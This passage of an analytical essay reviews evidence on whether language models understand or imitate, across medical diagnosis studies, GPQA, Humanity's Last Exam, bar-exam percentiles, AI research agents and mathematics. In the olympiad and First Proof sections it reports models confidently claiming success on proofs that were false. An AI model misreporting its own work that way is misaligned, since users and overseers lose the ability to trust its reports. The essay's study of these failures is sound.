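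The Boston emergency study scored lists much more generously. A list of five passed if it included the true diagnosis, even if the other four were poor suggestions. The same list could fail the MSD Manual question by leaving out one reasonable possibility. The two results are compatible because the models often name the right disease early but seldom produce exactly the list a textbook editor would.

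No doctors took this test. Rao and colleagues say they did not design the study to compare models with clinicians, yet they write that clinicians preserve uncertainty while models "collapse prematurely onto single answers". The failure rate can't support that contrast, because a list fails whether it has one condition too many or one too few. In the emergency department, where doctors and models took the same test, the doctors also did worst at triage. Rao and colleagues left optional reasoning settings switched off, so the scores may be below what some of these models can do.

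This study is also evidence against near-copying. The MSD Manual cases are on the public web, so they may well have been in the models' training data. A model that had stored the pages should have reproduced the complete lists, but the models mostly did not.

*Discrepancy between medical knowledge and clinical reasoning* provides better evidence of a weakness, from a prenatal diagnosis exam that doctors also took. Models matched or beat two doctors on questions that tested recall. On questions that required combining a patient's history with her test results, even the best model scored up to 25 points below the more senior doctor, a chief physician. We would expect this pattern from strong imitation, which should succeed when the answer is a stored fact and struggle when facts have to be combined. But the comparison rests on one chief physician in a narrow specialty, and the results for the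 emergency patients, whose records also had to be combined, suggest the opposite.

### Taking away the right answer

Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tried to directly separate reasoning from pattern matching. They replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers" in 100 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, a standard collection based on medical licensing exams. A clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice in 68 of the questions. Six models answered both versions of those 68.

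| Model | Correct, original | Correct, changed | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 63 | 57 | 8.8 |
| o3-mini | 65 | 54 | 16.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60 | 42 | 26.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 63 | 40 | 33.8 |
| GPT-4o | 58 | 33 | 36.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 55 | 29 | 38.2 |

The article's text and table differ on which of the three middle drops belongs to Claude, which to Gemini and which to GPT-4o, so those rows may be mixed up. Either way, every model did worse, and the two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, had the smallest drops.

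Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that truly reasoned would score the same on both versions, since the medicine has not changed. But a candidate who only had to find the best option in the original must now decide that every remaining option is wrong, not merely second best. This is harder when several treatments are defensible. In the example they print, the missing answer is "Reassurance", and a doctor who would have chosen it might still hesitate to reject a cheap and harmless test. Nobody gave the changed questions to doctors, so we don't know how many points a person who reasons would lose.

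The test doesn't reliably detect memory either. A model that had memorized the question and its answer could still correctly choose "None of the other answers" because "Reassurance" was missing. The test does expose one shortcut, which is to choose whichever option goes best with the words of the case. A model that used only this shortcut would get all 68 changed questions wrong. Llama got 29 right and DeepSeek-R1 got 57, so none of the models relied on it entirely, though the older kind of model seems to have relied on it heavily.

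These models all date from 2025 or earlier. The closest thing to a repeat with newer models is *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026), which removed the answer options altogether. It tested fourteen models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Pro, on four sets of medical questions. Average accuracy fell from 82.3 per cent with the options to 50.9 per cent without them.

Part of that fall comes from losing the chance to guess. If a model knows 50.9 per cent of the answers and picks at random among four options for the rest, it scores

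0.509 + 0.491 × 0.25 ≈ 63 per cent.

The other 19 points must have another source. Models may recognise a right answer that they could not have produced, as students do. Some questions, such as "Which of the following drugs is safe in pregnancy?", also have many acceptable answers without the options. The drop shows that the multiple-choice score overstates what the models can do unaided. Again there is no figure for doctors without the options, so their scores might fall just as much.

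Nananukul and Kejriwal also tested for memorization by showing models only the answer options and asking them to write the question. The strongest models could do this for about one question in four. This suggests that many of the questions were in their training data, although some sets of options reveal the topic. The models remained accurate on the questions they could not reconstruct, so their high scores don't seem to depend on remembering those specific questions.

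### When members of the public ask

Melanie Mitchell questioned whether a high exam score predicts good performance with patients. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, with 1,298 adults in the UK. Doctors wrote ten new scenarios about common problems, such as a sudden severe headache or symptoms of gallstones. Participants imagined being the patient and said which conditions might be responsible and what kind of help they needed, on a five-point scale from self-care to an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home.

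The models named at least one relevant condition 94.9 per cent of the time when the researchers gave them the full scenarios directly. People who used the same models named one less than 34.5 per cent of the time, significantly worse than people without a chatbot. People with chatbots chose the correct next step less than 44.2 per cent of the time, no better than people without one.

Much of the loss happened after the chatbot had mentioned a relevant condition, which it did in about 69 per cent of conversations on average across the three models. Roughly 26 percentage points were lost because the model didn't get the information it needed or misinterpreted it, and at least 34 more because people didn't include the chatbot's suggestion in their answers. This was partly understandable, since the chatbots suggested about two conditions per conversation, only a third of the suggestions were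 correct, and people had no good way to choose between them.

The researchers read a sample of 30 conversations and found that 16 began with only part of the relevant information. In seven of those, the person supplied more later. A GP who co-authored the study writes in Business Standard's *AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself* that the problem was "a failure of communication between human and machine", and that studies of newer systems suggest it remains.

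A failure of that kind is weak evidence of whether a model understands the medicine, because a specialist advising a frightened stranger by text message might do badly too. Two other results in the study bear on understanding. Given the whole scenario, the models chose the right kind of help only 56.3 per cent of the time, although they could nearly always name a relevant condition. And when two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Someone who knew why those symptoms are dangerous would not give both answers. These models therefore had gaps in their functional understanding, but they are from 2024 and all now well out of date.

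Bean and colleagues also found that the models' scores on MedQA questions about the same conditions were largely unrelated to how well people did when using the models. In several cases a model scored above 80 per cent on the exam questions while its users scored below 20 per cent. Tests in which a chatbot played the patient didn't predict people's results either. The exam therefore lacked construct validity as a measure of how well the models help members of the public.

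Language models improve some people's diagnoses more than others'. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a randomised trial of 68 students, in which those who could use a language model put the correct diagnosis first 77.5 per cent of the time, against 32.4 per cent for those who could not. Qualified doctors in another trial gained almost nothing. According to UVA Health's *Does AI Improve Doctors’ Diagnoses?*, 50 doctors had a median accuracy of 76.3 per cent with ChatGPT and 73.7 per cent without it, while ChatGPT alone scored above 92 per cent. The students knew enough to give the model the relevant facts, and they may have gained more because they knew too little to overrule it.

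### A trial with patients in a clinic

A chatbot that interviews patients doesn't have to rely on them to know which details matter. Researchers tested one, Google's AMIE, with 98 people who had appointments at a primary care clinic in Boston. In the trial, published in The Lancet, patients chatted with AMIE up to five days before their visit while doctors watched in real time, according to Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs*. In more than half of cases, AMIE's suggested diagnosis matched the one eventually confirmed.

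*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) reports that AMIE's lists of diagnoses and treatment plans were similar in overall quality to those of the clinic's own doctors, although AMIE had only the conversation and no access to medical records. The supervising doctors never had to stop a chat on the safety grounds they had set in advance, but Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) notes that they corrected or added to as many as six chats. Google's parent company paid for the trial, which took place at a single hospital, had no comparison group, and can't show whether patients end up healthier.

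AMIE's performance makes near-copying even less plausible, because AMIE had to choose each question based on what a particular person had just said, and no stored case contains that conversation. Its performance also suggests that poor history-taking is a weakness of the chatbots Bean's group tested rather than of language models in general.

### What pooled case reports could explain

Near-copying cannot be the main explanation of the models' success, because the studies tested them on private emergency records, newly written scenarios and live conversations. Strong imitation is much harder to rule out, because diagnosis is unusually well suited to it.

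Take a patient who is suddenly short of breath. Suppose that among published reports of such patients, pneumonia appears ten times as often as pulmonary embolism, a blood clot that blocks an artery in the lung. Suppose also that a swollen calf appears in 40 per cent of the reports of embolism and 2 per cent of those of pneumonia, and a recent long flight in 10 per cent and 1 per cent. If the two findings occur independently within each disease, a patient who has both gives odds of

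1/10 × 40/2 × 10/1 = 20

in favour of embolism. These are invented figures, but the method is real. Nothing in the calculation refers to veins, lungs or the way a clot travels from one to the other.

Brodeur and colleagues cite older systems, including one that the surgeon F. T. de Dombal and his colleagues described in the British Medical Journal in 1972. It applied this kind of calculation to 304 patients with acute abdominal pain and diagnosed about 92 per cent of them correctly, compared with 80 per cent for the most senior doctor to see each patient. Hardly anyone would say that it understood appendicitis, so beating doctors on real patients can't be enough to refute the view that a system works by association.

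Models can also learn from hindsight, because doctors write published reports after a scan, operation or autopsy has settled the diagnosis. A model that learns to continue a description of early symptoms with the diagnosis found later is imitating writers who knew more than the doctor at triage. It can therefore do better than doctors' first guesses even without averaging out many people's errors, and averaging will improve it further. This may be why o1's lead was greatest at triage. When little is known, the best answer is the most common cause of the few known findings, and a model trained on the medical literature has learned from far more examples than any one doctor. As test results come in, they point doctors to the same answer. However, a system that represented the diseases themselves could produce the same pattern, so it doesn't strongly favour either explanation.

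The 1972 program had help that o1 lacked, because somebody examined each patient and entered the findings in a fixed form. An emergency record consists of free-form notes, which might mention chest pain the patient denies, a clot her sister had, and a fever from last month. To use those notes, a model has to keep track of who had what and when, and a simple count of which words occur together would soon produce errors. The emergency results are therefore evidence that o1 does more than the crudest form of imitation. It could still be a system that reads the notes accurately and then associates findings with diseases by how often they appear together in print, though some would say such a system already represents the patient.

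The difference between knowing associations and knowing causes would show up in patients whose illnesses break the usual pattern, for example when a drug suppresses the fever that an infection normally produces. A doctor who understands the cause knows to discount the missing fever. But many textbooks mention this example, so a test would need exceptions that are easy to work out from physiology and that nobody has written about. Average scores over 76 emergency patients or 143 journal cases don't show how a model did on the few such patients, because they are combined with the many typical ones. Researchers have traced how a model reaches a diagnosis internally in one simple case, which is more direct evidence on this point than a higher score would be.

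## Models against PhD students: exam questions and research work

Imitation should help less with doctoral-level exam questions than with common illnesses, because the question writers look for problems whose answers nobody can look up. One such exam, a set of science questions called GPQA, popularised the phrase "PhD-level". In *Learning to reason with LLMs* (September 2024), OpenAI announced that its o1 model "exceeds human PhD-level accuracy" on GPQA. It added that this didn't make o1 more capable than a PhD in all respects, only better at some problems that a PhD would be expected to solve.

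### A test that defeats a search engine

In 2023, David Rein and colleagues published GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A), a set of 448 multiple-choice questions written by specialists in biology, physics and chemistry. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), other specialists in the same subjects, who had PhDs or were working towards them, got 65 per cent right, or 74 per cent leaving aside clear mistakes they recognised afterwards. Skilled people from other fields got 34 per cent, although they could use the web freely and spent an average of more than half an hour on each question.

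Developers usually report scores on GPQA Diamond, the 198 questions that both specialists answered correctly and most outsiders got wrong. Each question has four options, so the scores include lucky guesses, as they did on the medical tests. Removing these from a score s leaves

k = (s − 0.25) / 0.75,

which the last column of the table shows.

| Who answered | Questions | Score | Score without guessing |
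|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders with the web | All 448 | 34% | 12% |
| Specialists who checked the questions | All 448 | 65% | 53% |
| People with PhDs, recruited by OpenAI | Diamond | 69.7% | 60% |
| GPT-4 (2023) | Diamond | 39% | 19% |
| o1 (2024) | Diamond | 77.3% | 70% |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | Diamond | 96.3% | 95% |

Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* gives the newest score and compares it with the specialists' 65 per cent. That comparison is slightly off, because the specialists earned the 65 per cent on the whole set. On Diamond they scored 100 per cent by definition, because it includes only questions that both specialists answered correctly. OpenAI's recruits are a fairer comparison. GPT-6 Astra beats them by 27 points and misses about seven questions. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* no longer covers new models, because the leading ones all score around 95 per cent.

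### What 96 per cent leaves open

Guessing can't explain such a score. Near-copying might explain some of it, because the questions have been public since 2023 and today's models trained on later text. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) offers a little evidence against this. On six of the 165 Diamond questions it analysed, weaker models answered almost at random, while stronger models tended to agree on an answer that the key marks wrong. If the stronger models had memorised the key, they would have given its answer. Either the key is wrong on these questions or the stronger models share a mistake. A shared mistake would fit strong imitation fairly well, since the question writers made the wrong options tempting.

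*BenchMarker* (2026), an audit of twelve multiple-choice tests, found that 47 per cent of the questions in one of them were online. Leaving out questions with signs of contamination or shortcuts didn't change how the models ranked. This doesn't show that their scores were unaffected, because the ranking would also stay the same if every model had benefited equally.

Strong imitation is harder to rule out than near-copying. "Google-proof" means that an intelligent outsider couldn't find the answer in half an hour. Each fact the answer requires may still be in a textbook, where the outsider wouldn't know to look. A model has trained on far more textbooks than any chemist has read. GPQA goes beyond a test of recall because it also requires choosing the right facts and combining them.

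OpenAI's results by subject suggest that combining facts matters a good deal. Between GPT-4o and o1, the score rose from 59.5 to 92.8 per cent in physics and from 40.2 to 64.7 in chemistry, but only from 61.6 to 69.2 in biology. OpenAI attributes o1's progress to reinforcement learning and to more time spent working before it answers. The improvement was greatest in physics, where long calculations are common, so o1 probably didn't improve just by storing more facts. But OpenAI hasn't said whether the two models were trained on the same text. The figures also don't show whether o1's working represents a physical system or follows the patterns of worked solutions.

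Real doctoral entrance exams give similar results at a lower level. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Iranian Doctoral Entrance Exams* (2026) gave four models 433 questions in electrical and computer engineering. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro got about 80 per cent right, and Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 about 72. It made little difference whether the questions were in Persian or English, so the models' competence isn't tied to the words of one language. Questions with figures were much harder. Someone who understands a circuit can usually follow a diagram of it, so the models may lack understanding, but they may also just read images poorly, and the scores don't distinguish the two. There are no results for human candidates.

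### When the answer key is wrong

The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI created a harder exam, *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), when models began to score over 90 per cent on the older ones. It contains 2,500 questions, and Epoch AI counts nearly 1,000 contributors, who competed for $500,000 in prizes. The University of Sydney (2026) quotes a question about how many paired tendons a particular bone in a hummingbird supports.

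The organisers accepted only questions that leading models had failed. That rule keeps the exam hard, but it also raises the share of questions whose official answer is wrong. Suppose 5 of every 100 submitted questions have a wrong official answer, and models solve 80 per cent of the other 95. The rule then removes 76 sound questions and keeps 19. It keeps all five faulty ones, because a model that gives the true answer is marked wrong. Faulty questions then make up 5 of the 24 accepted questions, or 21 per cent.

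FutureHouse, a company that builds AI tools for searching scientific literature, checked the 321 chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam that had no pictures. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that published research contradicted about 30 per cent of the official answers and supported about half, while the remaining fifth depended on interpretation. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that the exam's reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question. Scale AI later ran its own check and estimated the error rate at 18 per cent.

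When an exam's answer key contains errors, a higher score doesn't always mean better understanding. If 18 per cent of the official answers are wrong, a candidate who always gives the true answer scores 82 per cent. To score 95 per cent, a candidate would have to match at least 13 of every 18 wrong answers. The candidate could do that by having seen the key or by making the same mistakes as the people who wrote it, but not by understanding the subject better.

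Models are still below that range on the original exam, and errors in the answer key lower their scores. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *HLE-Verified* that only 668 of the 2,500 questions were sound as published. They corrected 1,143 and set aside 689 they couldn't settle. The corrections raised eight models' scores by an average of 7 to 10 points. The researchers work for Alibaba, which makes language models, but physicists at Yale found a larger effect on physics questions.

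In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) took 202 physics questions from the exam and examined the 98 that GPT-5.6 Sol had got wrong in every attempt. They attributed 86 of these failures to a faulty question or official answer, 4 to faulty marking and 8 to the model. Removing the 86 questions raised the model's score from 47.3 to 78.7 per cent. The new score may be slightly too high, because nobody checked the questions on which the model had agreed with the official answer, and some of those answers may also be wrong. But a model that had memorised the official answers would not have failed the 86 questions.

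One of the model's real mistakes was in a problem about an exploding projectile, where all four attempts applied a rule about the centre of mass to the places where the fragments landed. That rule describes a single moment, but the fragments can land at different times. In another problem, three attempts carried over a minus sign from a paper that calculates a related but different quantity. We would expect such errors from a model that imitates well and reuses a familiar step where the wording looks right. However, students make them too, and only a small share of the model's answers contain them.

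### Ninetieth percentile of whom?

A comparison with people also depends on which people are chosen. When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it said the model had passed a simulated Uniform Bar Exam with a score in the top 10 per cent. Many American states use this exam to license lawyers. Stanford Law School's *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam* (2023) repeats the phrase "a watershed moment" from the researchers who ran the test.

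*Re‑evaluating GPT‑4's bar exam performance* (Martínez, 2024) traced the percentile to charts from the February sitting of the Illinois exam. Most people who take the exam in February failed it the previous July. Martínez kept GPT-4's reported score of 298 out of 400 and compared it with other groups' scores.

| Compared with | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| July candidates | 68th percentile | 86th | 48th |
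| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Those who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

(The article's abstract gives 48th instead of 45th for the whole exam in the last row.) These percentiles are estimates, since the examiners don't publish them. VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?* reports that the researchers who ran the test reject Martínez's conclusion. He reproduced their multiple-choice score but doubted how they had marked the essays, so the essay percentiles could be too high.

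Gilestro lists the bar exam among his cases of sceptics explaining away a performance, and he repeats the 90th percentile figure, but the performance itself needed checking. Another problem would remain whatever the comparison group: people sit the exam without books, while GPT-4 had a great deal of law stored in its parameters. Martínez therefore describes it as effectively taking an open-book exam. Melanie Mitchell objects to human tests in a legal setting because practising lawyers don't spend their days on multiple-choice questions.

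### Six days on an unpublished question

*Performance of LLMs on Stochastic Modeling Operations Research Problems* (2025) reports that the best models of its time were on a par with PhD students at coursework. But universities don't treat an exam as proof that a doctoral student can do research. In many subjects, students must pass a qualifying exam after their courses before they begin a dissertation. For the dissertation, they have to decide what evidence would settle a question, notice when an approach is failing and judge when the result is good enough to publish.

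In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested this part of the work. They took the main questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public. One question concerned the "personas" that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when the data given to a certain kind of model no longer resembles the data it was built for. They gave each question to an agent, a model that software runs in a loop so that it can carry out a long series of actions. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use, extra computing power and access to the open web for each question. An author from each original paper then reviewed the agent's paper as a conference referee would.

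The authors gave the two papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. Yet the agents had reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing set-ups and run hundreds of experiments, with human help for only one software bug. Most of the collaborators Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected such errors to stop the agents. The authors also found the agents' early ideas sensible and close to their own first attempts.

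The agents responded poorly when those ideas ran into difficulties. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but stopped after five. The other agent dismissed six approaches in fourteen hours on the basis of small tests, then wrote a paper arguing that the detector could not be built. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called that inference "a huge leap". Both agents left more than half of their budget for model use unspent, and both exceeded the conference's page limit.

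No doctoral student attempted the same questions in six days, and the original authors had worked for months, so we don't know how a person would have scored in that time. The original authors also knew that an AI had written the papers they were marking. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without human help. Two papers are also a tiny sample. Even so, the weaknesses the reviewers describe are too basic for bias to explain all of them.

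Papers by AI systems have sometimes passed peer review. In 2025 a conference workshop would have accepted one of three manuscripts by AI Scientist-v2. Acceptance is weaker evidence than it sounds, because referees often disagree. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the results implied that about half the accepted papers would be rejected if the process were repeated. Developers can also submit many papers and report only the ones that are accepted. If each of ten poor papers has a 10 per cent chance of acceptance, the chance that at least one is accepted is 65 per cent.

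### Understanding, judgement or reliability

In physics, GPT-5.6 Sol is somewhat unreliable, getting some questions right on one attempt and wrong on another. On the corrected questions from Humanity's Last Exam, it is right 78.7 per cent of the time but solves 91.4 per cent of them at least once in four attempts. The research failures look more systematic. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, the agent again ran tests that were too small and contributed nothing new. It did find more realistic data, and it used its whole budget in about two days, whereas the earlier agents had used too little of theirs.

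The agents also had some knowledge of what good research looks like. Each could send its draft to a separate copy of the model acting as a referee, which never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds. The referee criticized the traits in the personas study as "hand-picked", the same word the human reviewer used, and the agent responded by adding caveats. However, the referee saw only bad papers and might have rejected good ones too.

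Zyskind (2026), in *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, found a similar gap in a newer model. He took 40 research questions from newly accepted papers. When he asked GPT-6 Astra directly whether anyone had studied them, it correctly classified 98 per cent as open. Only 8 per cent of its ordinary answers about the same questions made this clear, and the rest made the questions sound partly studied. Across 22 models, the more capable ones classified the questions more accurately but had larger gaps between their classifications and their ordinary answers. When he built the answers from the model's own classifications, 95 per cent of Astra's answers made clear that the question was open.

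So the models often have the relevant knowledge but fail to use it at the right moment, which could reasonably be called a lack of judgement. These failures still count against their functional understanding of research, even where they know the subject well. Some of the agent study's co-authors attribute the failures to a lack of creativity, while others think the agents become locked into an early belief.

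Strong imitation could explain these failures. Published papers describe the approach that worked and seldom mention the ones that were abandoned, so a model has little text from which to learn when to start again. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that the models left budgets unspent for a similar reason, having learned from people, who take weeks to produce a paper, and not accounting for how much an agent can do in an hour. But a system with model-based competence might fail in the same way if its training had given it good representations of physics or statistics but little practice at managing a project. The failures are therefore better evidence about what "PhD-level" leaves out than about whether the models are parrots.

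Ansari and colleagues found the same limit in physics. They had GPT-based agents work on several open theoretical problems, and so far the agents haven't fully solved any of them. The same kind of agent has done considerably better on open problems in mathematics.

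## Models against mathematicians: from competitions to open problems

A proof is easier to judge than a diagnosis or a research paper, because people can check each step. Mathematical problems also vary widely in how closely they resemble a model's training data. Competition problems are new but can be solved with known techniques, while an open problem has no known solution for a model to copy.

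### Competition problems

In the spring of 2025, models still wrote poor proofs. For *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov and colleagues (2025) tested models on the six problems of that year's US Mathematical Olympiad within hours of their release and had experts mark the solutions. Gemini 2.5 Pro earned about a quarter of the points, and every other model earned less than 5 per cent, but the models generally claimed to have succeeded. They commonly tested a few small numbers and declared that the pattern always held. Similar models did well in competitions that require only a final number, so they seemed to have learned how to find answers and how proofs sound, but not how to prove things. Strong imitation would produce much the same results.

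By July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had a model that solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. Their scores were high enough for gold, though Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* notes that the medals were unofficial. The competition's coordinators marked Google's solutions, while three former medallists marked OpenAI's. According to Skuse, two Google DeepMind systems together solved four problems the year before. Google's 2025 model had access to good solutions of earlier problems and some general hints, which *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* compares with the far longer preparation of human contestants.

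OpenAI's model left the sixth problem unanswered. Two of its developers told Scientific American that this was a step forward because earlier models would have made something up. Recognising that you don't have a proof is part of knowing what a proof is, so the blank answer is slight evidence of functional understanding. But a model could also have learned to stop in such cases because training penalised false claims.

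The olympiad problems were new, so copying known solutions with small changes can't explain the gold medals. But a talented teenager must be able to solve an olympiad problem in an hour or two, and coaches teach a fairly standard set of techniques. A strong imitator trained on thousands of worked solutions could solve many of these problems by combining techniques from them.

### Unpublished problems

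FrontierMath, a test from the research institute Epoch AI, reduces how much a model can rely on published solutions. Mathematicians write new problems and keep most of them private, and each problem has a definite answer that a program can check. The hardest part, Tier 4, started in July 2025 with 50 research-level problems, of which the best model solved about 5 per cent. Epoch later corrected errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on the corrected Tier 4, which has 43 problems, in September 2026.

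Guessing can't explain such a score, because the answers are typically large numbers or complicated expressions. A blind guess at a ten-digit whole number is right once in nine billion tries. Near-copying could explain the score only if the problems had leaked. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to many of the problems, though it agreed not to train on them. However, the program checks only the answer, so a model that works out small cases and extends the pattern gets full marks if the pattern holds. The same method earned almost nothing on the US Olympiad.

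First Proof, a test by eleven mathematicians, asks models for proofs. According to *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI*, the mathematicians chose ten questions that they had solved in their own work but not published, released them on 5 February 2026 and posted the solutions on 13 February. The Sociable reports that in the mathematicians' own trials, models including GPT-5.2 Pro confidently produced proofs for all ten, but only two were correct. During the week, outside groups built networks of models that checked one another's work, and these solved one more. Google and OpenAI, using their own systems, at least partly solved eight, according to Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*. OpenAI says in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that at least a couple of the questions had been open for years before the mathematicians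 solved them.

Scott Armstrong, a mathematician at the Sorbonne, told Scientific American that colleagues were shocked by the first results. Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate who had used AI to solve an open problem himself, was somewhat disappointed. Both reactions are reasonable. The eight failed proofs had the vocabulary and confident conclusions of real ones, so they are good examples of imitation without understanding. The two valid proofs are harder to explain as imitation, but the models evidently couldn't distinguish them from the other eight. Mathematicians who understand a subject also make mistakes, but they seldom present ten proofs of which eight are false.

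### "Open" problems with published answers

The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website listing the more than a thousand problems left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had "found solutions" to ten unsolved ones. Bloom called this a dramatic misinterpretation, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. On his site, "open" meant only that he didn't know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found papers containing solutions. OpenAI's researchers deleted most of their posts and admitted the mistake.

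Some of these finds take more skill than looking up a title. Google's Gemini found a passing remark in a 1981 paper that solved one of the problems, although the paper's author had not known it was a problem. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Scientific American that it would be wrong to call the models just a search engine, since one had pointed him to a result that let him finish a proof. Finding such results requires a system to recognise the same mathematics in different words. Still, finding a solution in an old paper doesn't show that the model could have produced it, and any claim that a model has solved an open problem has to be checked against the literature first.

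New solutions followed soon after. Storyboard18's *OpenAI's latest model shows breakthroughs in solving longstanding math problems* reported that by January 2026 several problems on the site had moved from open to solved, with AI credited in many of the solutions. The success rate was low. Epoch AI tried 68 of Erdős's problems within a fixed budget and got solutions to two. Many of the problems that models solved first were minor ones that few people had tried, unlike the one they solved in May.

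### Points at distance one

In 1946, Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. A row of n points spaced one unit apart gives n − 1 pairs. A square grid with unit spacing gives more, because each point inside it has four neighbours at distance 1. The grid gives even more if we pick a longer distance that occurs in many directions and shrink the grid until that distance equals 1.

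| Square of the chosen distance | Neighbours of each inner point at that distance |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4 |
| 5 | 8 |
| 65 = 5 × 13 | 16 |
| 1,105 = 5 × 13 × 17 | 32 |
| 32,045 = 5 × 13 × 17 × 29 | 64 |

Each additional prime of the right kind doubles the number of neighbours but requires a larger grid. The primes keep getting bigger, so each doubling takes more points than the last, and the number of neighbours grows more slowly than any fixed power of n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better, meaning that for every ε > 0, the number of unit distances is less than n^(1+ε) once n is large enough.

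In May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the unit distance conjecture. Nine mathematicians, including Bloom and the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers, checked and simplified its argument. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) states that, for some fixed ε > 0, there are arbitrarily large sets of n points with at least n^(1+ε) pairs exactly one unit apart.

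The key idea prevents the cost of each doubling from rising. Treat each grid point as a number a + bi, where i² = −1. Among these numbers, 5 is no longer prime, because it equals (2 + i)(2 − i), and 13 equals (3 + 2i)(3 − 2i). Replacing a factor with its mirror image gives a different number of the same length:

(2 + i)(3 + 2i) = 4 + 7i and (2 + i)(3 − 2i) = 8 − i,

both at distance √65 from zero. Erdős stayed in this number system and brought in more and more primes. The model kept the primes fixed and moved through larger and larger number systems, where the same prime breaks into more and more factors. Every extra pair of factors offers another choice between a factor and its mirror image, and the prime never gets bigger.

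If f measures the size of the number system, the construction gives at most Aᶠ points and, apart from a factor of 2, at least Bᶠ unit distances. Here A and B are fixed numbers, with B larger than A. The number of unit distances is therefore at least

n^(log B / log A),

and the exponent is greater than 1 however large n becomes. If A were 100 and B were 110, it would be about 1.02. Will Sawin, one of the nine, later found an explicit exponent of 1.014114, which Senger (2026), in *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem*, compares with the best known upper limit of 4/3. For a million points, the extra 0.014114 multiplies n by only 1.2. The discovery is about what happens as n grows without limit.

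Larger number systems usually bring no net gain, because their elements become more spread out and may not factor uniquely. The model's method required a sequence of systems in which both effects stay limited, and such sequences have been known since Golod and Shafarevich's work in the 1960s. Other researchers had shown how to make chosen primes split completely throughout such a sequence. The model's way of producing many numbers of length 1 resembles one that Ellenberg and Venkatesh had used for another purpose, and engineers had already used the same sequences in error-correcting codes.

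The new step was to apply these tools to this problem with number systems that grow without limit. Sawin explains that people had missed it because replacing Erdős's number system with any other single one gives the same bound, so there is no sign that changing the system helps. Jacob Tsimerman, another of the nine, had briefly looked for a counterexample and thought of letting the systems grow, but found this a "very scary dynamic" that takes a lot of time and often fails. Arul Shankar describes the argument as very human but extremely ingenious, and thinks it shows that models can have original ideas and carry them out.

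Melanie Matchett Wood is more cautious. She believes that the experts who wrote the commentary would have found a counterexample if somebody had brought them together to look for one, but without the model's proof, nobody would have had a reason to bring them together. She also complains that the model's paper did not properly cite closely related work. A person who omitted those citations would presumably not have known the work, whereas the model had in some sense read it all.

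### Could an imitator have found it?

No proof existed to copy, so near-copying is ruled out. Strong imitation is also hard to reconcile with the result, because a model that gives the experts' most likely answer should repeat a mistake that most of them share, and most experts wrongly believed Erdős's conjecture. Gowers had thought about the problem a little, and it never occurred to him to try to disprove it. Yet Shankar, who read the record of the model's working, reports that a large majority of its reasoning consisted of attempts to build a counterexample.

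A defender of strong imitation can reply that the model followed the experts' methods rather than their opinion. Mathematicians often write that if a proof won't come, one should look for a counterexample. Gowers develops this thought into a rough measure of difficulty,

2ᵏ + t,

where k is the length in bits of the shortest set of hints that would let an expert find the proof, and t is the time the expert would then need. Someone without the hints can try them all, which takes about a thousand attempts for 10 bits and a trillion for 40. For the unit-distance problem, he suggests three hints. The first two are to look for a counterexample and to build on the standard construction. The third, which came from Sawin, is to try number systems of increasing size while keeping the primes small.

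These are short hints, and Gowers suspects that Larry Guth and Nets Katz's 2010 solution of a related Erdős problem would have needed much longer ones, though he says he is speculating wildly. He first misheard that the model had proved the conjecture, and was relieved to learn that it had disproved it, because he could imagine a machine finding a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky.

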